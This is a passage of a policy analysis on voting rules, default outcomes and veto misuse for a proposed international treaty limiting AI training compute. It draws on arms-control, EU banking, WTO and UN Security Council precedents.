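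The plan depends on allies who would have no vote if the council consisted only of the United States and China. Those two could agree to cut chip production and leave the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to bear much of the loss in revenue. Those three governments could then refuse to cooperate, or sell to countries outside the agreement. Forethought lists such threats as a way for smaller countries to win concessions from Washington. A council seat would give them a less destructive way to object, and the other members would learn of their objections before relying on their cooperation.

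Taiwan is an awkward case because China would not accept it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting it as a separate customs territory under the name Chinese Taipei. Forethought's draft uses the same name and invites "economic areas" to join, so Taiwan might be able to hold a chip-supply seat on similar terms.

Countries that neither build AI nor supply its parts have a different claim to a veto, because a catastrophe that started in an American or Chinese data centre could kill their citizens too, while most of the profits from taking the risk would go elsewhere. They would presumably accept less risk than the leading powers, though some might want looser limits in the hope of cheaper technology. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily* (经济日报), complains that developing countries are seriously under-represented and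 that AI governance is falling behind the technology.

Including them also has a practical benefit, because governments that have no part in decisions will probably be less willing to enforce them. Forethought associates weighted voting with lower compliance. These states may join the agreement even without a say in its decisions. MIRI worries that small countries will stay out because monitoring costs them more relative to their economies, and that researchers will move to countries outside the agreement. It proposes to win these countries over with access to supervised computing, technical help and shared costs, and to impose trade penalties on those that refuse. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it openly gives five of them a special status.

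An international AI body can represent affected countries without giving each of them a veto. The IAEA, for example, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and lets its members elect the other 22. The board decides most questions by simple majority, so no country can block an inspection report alone.

### An organisation without the United States

Many developing countries have already joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, but its task is much softer. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. The United States was not among the founders. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*,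 from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, counts ten African and twelve Asian signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these involves inspecting data centres or limiting AI training.

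More countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 6 November China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), making China the first country to do so. Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the organisation had 38 founding members and would concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

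We could not find the voting rule of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The official announcements don't give it, and the ratification decision, published in 北京日报 as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long and doesn't reproduce the agreement. We therefore don't know whether China has a veto as founder and host, or whether the other members could outvote it. The answer would help anyone drafting an AI security treaty, because it would show how much formal control China asks for in an organisation it designed.

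### A council with chambers

A drafter could adapt the Seabed Authority's method to AI. Suppose a council has fifteen seats. The United States and China form one chamber, four chip-supplying members form a second, and nine governments elected by the other members form a third. A proposal needs nine votes and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it.

The United States and China could then block a proposal together, but neither could block one alone, because one vote out of two is not a majority. Three of the four chip suppliers could also block a proposal, as could five of the nine elected members. Each of the two AI powers would have an index of 10.9 percent, each chip supplier 7.1 percent and each elected member 5.5 percent. Proposals would pass in 21 percent of vote combinations, compared with 30 percent if the council needed nine votes and had no chambers.

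For the two AI powers, this is the joint-objection rule, which did better than individual vetoes in the invented example unless adopting an unsound proposal was much worse than losing a sound one. It also protects them from a majority of countries that have no AI industry and would bear none of the costs of a limit. But it doesn't protect either power from the other. If China sided with the rest of the council, the United States would have to accept the result, and it might well refuse to join on those terms.

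One way to meet that objection is to set different rules for tightening and loosening restrictions. The United States and China could each have a delayed veto over cuts that nobody could foresee at signing, such as a ceiling below the agreed range. The council could raise a ceiling or approve a new category of exemptions only if both countries agreed and neither of the other chambers had a majority against it. Countries that share the danger but don't build the models could then stop the two leading powers from agreeing to take more risk, which they cannot do under the November draft.

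## What happens when the states disagree or the deadline passes

A treaty that names its veto holders must also set a default outcome for when those governments disagree or let a deadline pass. The choice of default can matter more than the number of vetoes.

Suppose fifteen governments decide by consensus, and the technical body wants to cut the training ceiling from $10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If the cut needs consensus to take effect, one objection keeps the old ceiling in place. If the cut takes effect at once and only consensus can cancel it, one supporter keeps the new ceiling in place against fourteen objections. Both rules require consensus and treat every government alike, but they produce opposite results when the governments disagree.

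### Two rules for starting an inspection

Two arms control treaties set opposite defaults for the same kind of decision. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all the council's members vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

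The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) requires its 51-member Executive Council to approve an on-site inspection before it can begin. At least 30 members must vote yes within 96 hours of the request, and the suspected country gets up to 72 of those hours to explain itself. If fewer than 30 vote yes, preparations for the inspection stop.

Both treaties bar the accuser and the suspect from voting. The chemical weapons council has 41 seats, so a three-quarters majority is 31 votes. If both countries sit on the council, the suspect needs 31 of the other 39 members to vote to block the inspection. On the test ban council, it needs only 20 of the other 49 to withhold a yes vote, because that leaves 29 yes votes at most, one short of the number required. Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

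| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Members who can vote | 39 | 49 |
| Result if nobody votes | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Members the suspect needs | 31 voting against | 20 not voting yes |
| Members the accuser needs | 9 not voting against | 30 voting yes |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Vote combinations that lead to an inspection | Over 99.9% | About 8% |

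Neither treaty gives any government a veto, but it is fairly hard to start an inspection under one treaty's rule, while the other's makes inspections very hard to stop.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Nobody has been able to use the test ban treaty's procedure, because that treaty is not in force. All 44 countries on its list must ratify it first, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

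The convention's record suggests that an easy default does not lead to many malicious requests. The council's power to consider charging an accuser for an abusive request may also deter governments. But governments may hold back justified requests too, because accusing another state in public could force them to reveal intelligence or prompt a request in return. In both treaties only states can request an inspection, so the default has no effect until one of them is willing to accuse another. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting the technical body request inspections as well.

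Under the chemical weapons rule, stopping an inspection would take 12 votes on the September draft's council of fifteen. If the accuser and the suspect both had seats, neither could vote, so 12 of the other 13 members would have to agree. On the November draft's council of two, the accuser and the suspect would be the only members, so nobody could vote and every request for an inspection would succeed.

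### Changing the default during an inspection

A treaty can also use different defaults at different stages of one decision. The test ban does this once inspectors are in the country.

| Stage | Result if the council does nothing | Votes needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | No inspection | 30 in favour |
| Continue after a progress report, due within 25 days | Inspection continues | 26 against |
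| Drill into the ground | No drilling | 26 in favour |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | Inspection ends | 26 in favour |
| End early, as the inspectors recommend | Inspection ends | 34 against ending |

A suspected state that loses the first vote will find it much harder to stop the inspection afterwards. Twenty absent governments could have blocked the inspection at that vote, but after the progress report it continues unless 26 governments vote within 72 hours to stop it. More intrusive steps, such as drilling, still need approval. The inspectors can also close the case if the suspected activity turns out to be innocent, unless two thirds of the council votes to continue.

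An AI treaty could treat a pause in a training run the same way. The technical body could start the pause without a vote, but the pause would end after thirty days unless the independent panel confirmed the danger. The technical body therefore could not turn the pause into a permanent ban by doing nothing.

### Closing a bank in a day

The European Union (EU) has a procedure for decisions that cannot wait even 96 hours. When a large bank fails, depositors may withdraw their money faster than governments can meet. An expert agency, the Single Resolution Board, can therefore sell the bank or impose losses on its owners and creditors, which the EU calls "resolution". The EU's *Article 18* (2014) sets out the steps.

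1. The European Central Bank (ECB) finds that the bank is failing or likely to fail. The board can make this finding itself if it notifies the ECB and the ECB does not act within three days.
2. The board checks that nothing else would save the bank in time and that resolution is in the public interest. It then adopts a plan and sends it to the European Commission.
3. The Commission has 24 hours to endorse the plan or object to the parts that involve discretion.
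4. During the first 12 hours, the Commission may ask the Council, where national ministers sit, to reject the plan as contrary to the public interest. It may also ask the Council to rule on a large change in the money that the plan takes from a shared fund. Ministers decide by simple majority.
5. If the Commission objects, or the ministers approve a change to the money, the board has eight hours to revise the plan.

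No government can block a plan alone, including the government of the country where the bank is based. The ministers can vote only if the Commission asks them to. If they reject a plan on public interest grounds, national authorities must wind up the bank under their own law, so a government gains little by objecting just to buy time.

That last feature could be useful in an AI treaty. If governments rejected a lower training ceiling, the old ceiling could return with conditions, such as continuous monitoring of every run between the two ceilings. Governments would then have to weigh the lower ceiling against supervised training rather than against no restriction.

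The deadline also required changes to how ministers work. The Council of the European Union's *Decision 2016/228* (2016) provides for written votes on these plans and lets ministers work from drafts in a single language. A council of governments on AI would need similar arrangements before its first emergency, or its members could miss a 24-hour deadline while waiting for translations.

### Banco Popular, June 2017

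Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that had announced heavy losses, was the first to go through this procedure. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024) gives the sequence of events. Customers withdrew huge sums in the first days of June 2017. On 5 June the bank asked twice for emergency loans, and Spain's central bank then said it could provide no more. The ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail on 6 June.

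At 3.12 the next morning, Banco Santander offered to buy Banco Popular for one euro. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017), the Commission received the board's plan at 5.13 and endorsed it the same day. The Commission did not ask ministers to object, so they had nothing to vote on. Banco Popular then continued in business as part of Santander (Single Resolution Board, 2017).

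The board had started preparing long before that night. It had adopted a plan for the bank in December 2016, hired the accounting firm Deloitte on 23 May to value it, and approved a search for buyers on 3 June. Even so, the valuation was rough, ranging from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion, with a best guess of minus €2 billion.

The people who lost money could challenge the decision only afterwards. They filed about 100 lawsuits, and the EU's General Court dismissed the five it had chosen as test cases, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The law also requires an independent valuer to check whether owners and creditors lost more than they would have in an ordinary insolvency. If they did, the shared fund can compensate them.

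The procedure was quick again in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The ECB found on 27 February that the Croatian subsidiary of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was failing or likely to fail. The Commission endorsed the subsidiary's sale on 1 March.

### Whether silence counts as consent

The law behind the bank procedure requires the Commission either to endorse the experts' plan or to object to it, but does not specify what happens if the Commission does neither. People often describe the procedure as one in which the plan takes effect unless someone objects, and the European Parliament summarised the original law in roughly those terms.

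The courts have since narrowed the experts' power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) repeats a ruling from June 2024 that a plan has no binding legal effect until the Commission endorses it. If the Commission stayed silent, the plan would probably bind nobody. The procedure is therefore closer to a fast approval than to a non-objection procedure, in which an expert decision takes effect automatically if the deadline passes without an objection.

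In March 2026 the European Union amended the law, and since June the Commission has also been able to reject a plan because the proposed use of public money or the shared fund would break the EU's rules on aid. A plan that uses such money cannot take effect until the Commission has cleared it.

The board has more freedom when it decides not to act. According to the Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice confirmed that the board can refuse to resolve a failing bank without anyone's endorsement. This is a reasonable default for banks, because the failing bank then goes through ordinary insolvency. An AI treaty has no such fallback, so if the experts need permission to restrict a dangerous training method but not to ignore it, the method remains legal while they wait.

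A drafter who wants silence to count as consent should say so explicitly. The sentence could read: "If the council has not rejected the measure by the deadline, the measure binds all parties without further approval." The drafter should also specify when the period for rejection begins, or a government could claim that it never received the proposal.

### How the EU can change its AI threshold

The EU AI Act of 2024 is closer to a true non-objection procedure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the November draft. The Act does not ban these models, but it gives their developers extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

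Article 51 lets the Commission change this threshold as algorithms and chips improve. Under Article 97, the Commission consults national experts, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council. The change takes effect if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and the change can take effect sooner if both say they will not object.

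An objection requires a majority of Parliament's members, or at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. No government can therefore block a change alone, and eight governments can stop the Council from blocking one by refusing to object. Either Parliament or the Council can also take the power away from the Commission altogether.

The old threshold applies during the wait. If training costs fall to a third each year, a six-month wait makes the threshold 73 percent looser in effect. Article 97 of the AI Act has no urgency procedure for this problem, though some other EU laws do. Under the animal health law of 2016, for example, certain urgent measures apply immediately and remain in force unless Parliament or the Council objects.

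The Commission can act more quickly on a single dangerous model. Without waiting three months, it can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. An AI treaty could similarly let the technical body restrict one model or training method at once while a general change to the threshold goes through a slower process.

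The same default applies when the Commission raises the threshold. If it moved the figure from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP and nobody objected in time, developers of many models would no longer have extra duties. This is probably acceptable for the EU because those duties are fairly modest and it can restore them. But a treaty that bans training above a ceiling should not let the ceiling rise just because nobody objected in time.

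### The stricter limit holds until everyone accepts the looser one

The better default depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In the invented example with two veto holders, individual vetoes were better than joint objection only if adopting an unsound proposal did more than 2.7 times as much harm as losing a sound one.

The ratio is probably below 2.7 for cuts to the training ceiling, which are easy to undo, so governments should be able to cancel a cut only if they all object. The ratio is probably well above 2.7 for increases, which are not easy to undo, so any single veto holder should be able to block an increase.

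This gives an asymmetric rule:

- A tightening stands unless all veto holders reject it.
- A loosening takes effect only if all veto holders accept it.

Both halves follow from one principle, which is that the stricter of two limits applies until every veto holder accepts the looser one.

A simple model shows where the ceiling would settle. Suppose that veto holder $i$ wants a ceiling of $s_i$ FLOP, and that the experts will propose cuts until the ceiling reaches $e$. Measure every figure by what it would have permitted on the day of signing, so that a fixed ceiling rises as training methods improve. Under the asymmetric rule, the ceiling settles at about

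$$\max\left(e,\ \min_i s_i\right).$$

The strictest government will not join the others in rejecting a cut while the ceiling is above the level it wants. Once the ceiling reaches that level, all the governments will reject any further cut.

If a cut needs every veto holder's consent instead, the ceiling drifts upwards until even the most permissive government thinks that it is too loose. It settles at about

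$$\max\left(e,\ \max_i s_i\right).$$

Suppose five governments want ceilings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the experts are willing to go as low as $10^{23}$ FLOP.

| Veto holders | Ceiling if a cut needs every holder's consent | Ceiling if a cut stands unless every holder rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments that want 2 and 4 | $4 \times 10^{23}$ | $2 \times 10^{23}$ |
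| All five governments | $5 \times 10^{23}$ | $1 \times 10^{23}$ |

With the usual default, increasing the number of veto holders from two to five raises the ceiling by 25 percent. Reversing the default lowers the ceiling by 50 percent with two veto holders and by 80 percent with five.

The rule fits best within a range of ceilings that governments agreed on when they signed. Within that range, a council of two would get the same result by letting a majority overturn a cut, because a majority of two members is both of them. Below the range, each government should keep its delayed veto.

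### One cut and one increase

Suppose the agreed range is $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the United States and China hold vetoes. The technical body finds that a new training method makes models much more capable, and the director-general cuts the ceiling from $10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{23}$. The United States supports the cut and China objects.

The cut would lapse after thirty days under the November draft, but it remains in force under the asymmetric rule. China can try to persuade the United States to join its objection, but it cannot end the cut by voting no, missing the meeting or asking for another study. If both governments object, the old ceiling returns.

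A year later, developers have found better ways to contain dangerous models, and the technical body proposes raising the ceiling to $6 \times 10^{23}$. China accepts, but the United States has not finished its review when the deadline passes, so the ceiling stays at $3 \times 10^{23}$.

The United States may simply have been slow, in which case developers in both countries lose several useful months. They can still run smaller projects, and the technical body can make the same proposal again the following month. Falling training costs also make up for some of the loss. If these costs fall threefold a year and the experts don't change the ceiling, developers will need less than eight months to reach the capability that the higher ceiling would have allowed.

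### Could a rival use tightening as a weapon?

A government could defend a needless cut because the cut hurts its rival more. Suppose that the experts made a mistake, and that the lower ceiling costs American developers $a$ and Chinese developers $b$. If the United States values each dollar that China loses at $\lambda$ dollars, it will want to keep the cut whenever

$$\lambda b > a.$$

If a cut causes equal losses in both countries, the United States gains from it only if it cares more about hurting China than about protecting its own companies, so $\lambda$ must exceed 1. If China loses four times as much, $\lambda$ only needs to exceed a quarter. A cut is therefore more useful as a weapon when the losses are uneven. A general compute ceiling restricts developers in both countries, though it hurts a country that is trying to catch up more than one that has already trained its best models.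 A rule against a particular type of chip could affect one country almost exclusively. Drafters should apply the asymmetric rule to general limits and leave rules aimed at particular technologies under ordinary voting or a delayed veto.

A rival also cannot start a cut under this rule, because only the technical body can propose one. This is why $e$ appears in the formula. Even if the United States wanted to stop all Chinese training, the ceiling would go no lower than the experts were willing to propose, and the agreed range would limit what they could propose.

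There still needs to be a way to reverse a mistaken cut without the rival's consent. The treaty could require an independent panel to repeat the tests within sixty days and restore the old ceiling if the results don't support the cut. In the earlier example, such a panel caught 80 percent of unsound proposals, so a rival could still exploit 4 of 20 unsound cuts. The treaty should say that restoring the ceiling this way does not count as a loosening, or either government could block it.

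Compensation, as in the EU's bank law, would help a little because members could easily refund the cost of idle chips, but it could not restore a lost lead in AI.

The November draft already exposes both countries to much of this danger, because each country's inspectors can refuse the other's training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP. The asymmetric rule would add risk mainly for smaller runs and for the size of cluster that members must monitor. More seriously, a government could gain influence over the technical body and decide which cuts it proposes.

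### How a veto came back at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows what can happen when members give up a veto over decisions but keep one over the people who make them. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute needed consensus to become binding, so the losing country could block it.

The WTO's founding members reversed the default, so since 1995 a panel's ruling has taken effect unless a party appeals or every member agrees to reject it. Rulings by the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, also take effect unless every member agrees to reject them. The country that won would have to agree too, so members have never rejected a ruling this way.

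Appointments to the Appellate Body still needed ordinary consensus, so a seat stayed empty if members could not agree on a replacement. The body's seven judges served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal.

In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, a judge on the World Trade Organization's appeals court, the Appellate Body, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. It complained that the judges exceeded their authority, treated their past rulings as binding and missed a 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear a case. The last term ended on 30 November 2020, and the court still had no judges in 2025.

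Countries that lose WTO cases regained the power to block rulings when the WTO's appeals court ran out of judges. A panel's ruling cannot take effect until any appeal is over, and no appeal can finish while the court has no judges. Indonesia appealed in December 2022 after losing a case the EU had brought against its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same in January 2023 after losing cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

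A different default for appointments could have prevented this, such as keeping judges in office until members chose their successors, or letting members vote after six months without consensus. The WTO's general rules allow votes when consensus fails, but its dispute settlement rules require consensus for these appointments. The EU, China and other members have run a substitute appeals system since 2020, but it binds only the countries that join it, and the United States has not joined.

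The United States had real complaints about the judges, and a member that cannot reject a ruling has few other ways to press them. This suggests that governments should have a lawful way to correct the experts, such as a joint objection or an independent review, so that they have less reason to block appointments.

### Choosing the director-general

The WTO also had trouble choosing its head. Director-General Roberto Azevêdo left on 31 August 2020, a year before his term ended. In October, three ambassadors who had consulted the members reported that Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria had the most support. The United States objected, and the decision stalled. Members could not agree on an acting head either, so four deputies shared the work. Okonjo-Iweala was appointed on 15 February 2021, after a new American administration dropped the objection.

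A vacancy of five and a half months would be worse for an AI body, because neither 2025 draft makes clear who else could lower a threshold in an emergency. A fixed training ceiling would also become about 65 percent looser in effect over that time.

A government could also use its vote on the appointment to recover a veto that the treaty took away. Suppose the United States wants a ceiling of $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and China wants $10^{24}$. Under the asymmetric rule, a director-general who favours $3 \times 10^{23}$ can lower the ceiling to that level, because the United States will refuse to join an objection. But the November draft requires both countries to agree on the director-general. If China holds out for someone who would never propose less than $10^{24}$, then $e$ is $10^{24}$ and the ceiling stays there, the same result as if China could veto every cut.

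Under the September draft, ten of fifteen members can appoint the director-general, and no government can refuse a candidate alone. The test ban treaty goes further by giving the choice to a conference of all members. If the members can't reach consensus, they keep trying for another 24 hours, after which two thirds of those present and voting can decide.

A two-thirds rule cannot break a deadlock in a council of two, because both members would have to agree. The two governments could instead start from a list of three qualified candidates for director-general and each remove one name. Suppose the candidates would propose ceilings of 3, 5 and 10 times $10^{23}$ FLOP. The United States would remove the most permissive candidate and China the strictest, leaving the one who favours $5 \times 10^{23}$. This method always produces a director-general, but it gives considerable power to whoever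 writes the list. The conference of all parties could choose the names by a two-thirds vote, which would also give countries outside the council some influence.

The treaty should still provide for a vacancy. If the old director-general stays until a successor takes office, a government that likes the incumbent can block every replacement, but leaving the post empty gives a government that dislikes strict limits a reason to delay the appointment. The safest default is probably for a deputy, chosen at the same time and by the same method as the director-general, to take over automatically with full emergency powers. A deadline for the conference to choose a permanent successor would stop the deputy from staying indefinitely.

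Budgets and inspectors need similar defaults. If members must approve each year's budget by consensus, one government can stop inspections by blocking the budget, unless the previous year's budget continues automatically. An inspected country could also reject every inspector, since both drafts let it reject them individually. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have thirty days to object to names on the list of inspectors, and are taken to accept anyone they don't object to. Once a country has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team.

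## How vetoes are misused and what limits the misuse

Good defaults reduce the damage a veto can do, but a government that keeps one can still use it for purposes the treaty never intended. Three kinds of misuse have caused the most trouble at the UN Security Council:

- **Shielding.** A government protects itself or an ally from investigation.
- **Trading.** A government withholds its consent until it gets something unrelated.
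- **Closure.** A government ends an inconvenient inspection body by refusing to renew it.

In January 1997, China used its veto to bargain over an unrelated dispute. It blocked 155 military observers from going to monitor a ceasefire in Guatemala because Guatemala had supported Taiwan at the UN. Ten days later, after talks with Guatemala, it let the mission go ahead. On an AI council, a government could similarly hold up the inspectors' budget until a rival dropped a tariff.

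Shielding and closure often occur together, because closing an inspection body is an effective way to stop its next report. Russia has done this to several UN teams of experts, including one that investigated chemical attacks in Syria and one that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

### The team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russian and American support, set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which could then say whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who.

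By October 2016 the team had blamed the forces of the Syrian government, a Russian ally, for three attacks. It later investigated the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Its mandate was due to end on 17 November 2017, and the Council voted four times on whether to extend it.

| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One more year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
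| 16 November | One more year (American text) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | One more year, with changes (Bolivian text) | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | 30 more days (Japanese text) | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Bolivia's text had too few votes to pass. Russia vetoed the other three, and only Bolivia joined it in voting against them.

In October, Russia argued that the Council should read the team's report on Khan Shaykhun, due in two days, before voting on whether to renew the team's mandate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia proposed adjourning until 7 November and lost that vote by 8 to 4. Other members didn't want to wait because a late renewal in 2016 had kept the team from working for months, and many experienced staff had left.

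The report, published on 26 October, blamed Syria. Russia rejected its findings and said it would now accept an extension only if the Council corrected the team's "fundamental flaws". This complaint had some merit. Egypt, which voted for renewal in October, also wanted better methods and visits to the sites of attacks.

Japan's draft resolution would have kept the Joint Mechanism going for 30 days while the UN Secretary-General drew up proposals on its methods. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017), the American ambassador said the resolution's wording was almost the same as part of Russia's own draft. Russia vetoed it anyway, which suggests that Russia cared more about stopping the Mechanism than about reforming it.

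### The vote of June 2018

The team's supporters then turned to the OPCW, where no government has a veto. According to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, eleven governments called a special session of the OPCW's members, who voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let OPCW staff identify the attackers in Syria.

The decision needed two thirds of those voting yes or no, and it got 77 percent. If abstentions had counted, it would have got 62 percent and failed.

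Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame to a state. Opponents of the decision also said the OPCW would need a treaty amendment to do so. Any member can block an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so accepting that argument would have given Russia its veto back.

The opponents then tried to block funding for the new work. In October 2018 the OPCW's 41-member council voted 27 to 5 for a budget that included it, one vote short of the required two thirds of all members. The full conference passed the budget the next month by 99 votes to 27.

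The new team started work in June 2019 and had published five reports by January 2026. Four blamed Syrian government forces and one blamed Islamic State. After the first report, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. The decision that created the team, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), has no end date, so no one can end the team's work by blocking a renewal.

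The workaround caused delays and limited investigators' access. The new team's first report appeared in April 2020, two and a half years after the old team's last one. According to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, and it cannot formally find that a state has broken the convention. It also had no access to Syria for its investigations until President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The fifth report concerns a chlorine attack in October 2016, more than nine years before the report was published.

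In May 2026 inspectors and Syria's new authorities disclosed a hidden stock of munitions, including bombs that matched those used at Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) reports that the new government has also detained 18 suspects. The discovery supports the finding Russia rejected in 2017, though Russia still disputes the investigations.

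### The panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea

From 2009 a UN panel of experts reported on how North Korea evaded the sanctions against its nuclear and missile programmes. For 14 years the Security Council renewed the panel's mandate unanimously. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted to renew it again, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution.

Russia said the sanctions were out of date and that the panel had become biased towards the West, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia had also demanded that all the sanctions expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The United States said Russia cast it because the panel had started reporting on Russia's own violations. By then North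 Korea was supplying Russia with munitions and missiles for its war in Ukraine.

The timing supports the American explanation. Crisis Group notes that Russia voted to renew the panel in March 2022 and March 2023, after invading Ukraine. Hostility towards the West therefore can't be the whole reason for the veto. In August 2023 Russia also vetoed the renewal of sanctions on Mali, and this closed another UN panel, which had reported on Russian paramilitaries.

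Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace the UN panel. The MSMT published its first report on 29 May 2025, thirteen months after the panel's mandate ran out (MSMT, 2025). The report covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, neither of which could block it.

The MSMT, which replaced the UN panel, has less independence and less standing. The panel included Russian and Chinese experts, while the MSMT consists of the United States and ten of its allies and partners. Its next reports could still be accurate, but the MSMT acknowledges in *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) that it depends on open sources and on what its own governments choose to share. To make up for some of this, it told 35 countries in advance what the report would say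 about them and included any substantive replies. North Korea dismissed the MSMT as a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*).

A South Korean human rights group says that North Korea's banned coal exports have recovered without UN oversight (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The UN panel might not have prevented this, because it could only report violations. The group says that the coal moves through China and Russia, which would have had to stop it.

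Members of an AI agreement could also set up their own monitoring team, much as some Wassenaar members tightened export controls without Russia. The team could publish satellite images of a suspicious data centre, but it couldn't get inside. The OPCW's team also had difficulty getting access in Syria, even though a treaty backed its work.

### Barring a government from its own case

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. The rule doesn't cover votes on sanctions or the use of force.

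The UN Charter requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Governments followed this rule a few times in the UN's early years. The last clear case was in 1960, when Argentina abstained on its own complaint that Israeli agents had kidnapped Adolf Eichmann from its territory. Since then, members have avoided the rule by calling a conflict a "situation" instead of a "dispute", or by denying that they are a party to it, and nobody is responsible for checking these claims.

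The rule would probably not have saved either team. The North Korean panel monitored sanctions, which the rule doesn't cover, and in 2017 Russia was protecting an ally that had no seat on the Council.

An AI treaty could use a clearer test, such as barring a government from voting on whether to inspect a site on its own territory or one run by its own companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention already excludes the suspected state in a similar way. The suspect's ally could still vote, which matters little under majority voting, but an ally with a veto could block the inspection. On a council of two, excluding the suspect would leave only the accuser, so three outside judges chosen in advance could decide instead.

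### Making a government explain itself

UN General Assembly resolution 76/262, adopted in April 2022, requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member of the Security Council casts a veto, and to offer that member the first turn to speak. The member can stay silent, and nothing happens if its reasons are poor, although people often describe the rule as a duty to explain a veto.

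The resolution doesn't seem to have deterred much. It was in force when Russia closed the North Korean panel. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate complained that the United States had used its own veto four times in five months to protect Israel.

Stated reasons can still serve as evidence. In October 2017 Russia said it wanted to read a report before voting, and in November it had the report and vetoed anyway. If Russia had said nothing in October, its change of argument would have been harder to see.

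A stronger rule for an AI council would cancel a veto unless the government gave written reasons within a week and named the measurement or test it disputed. Governments would learn to write plausible objections, and some would say their real reasons were secret. But an independent panel could check whether a technical claim was true, and a government that cited only its national interest could no longer present its veto as a technical correction.

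### Letting a wider assembly decide

Since 1950 the General Assembly has been able to take up a threat to peace when a veto blocks the Security Council, but it can only recommend action. In March 2022 it voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and Russia ignored the demand.

The 2018 OPCW vote achieved more because the members needed nothing from Russia. They could instruct the OPCW's staff and pay for the work themselves. An assembly can therefore override a veto on opening an investigation or publishing a report, but it has much less power to change what a major country does at home.

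Overriding a veto also makes a decision less legitimate, because a large majority of governments can represent a much smaller majority of people. China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people, both voted against the 2018 decision.

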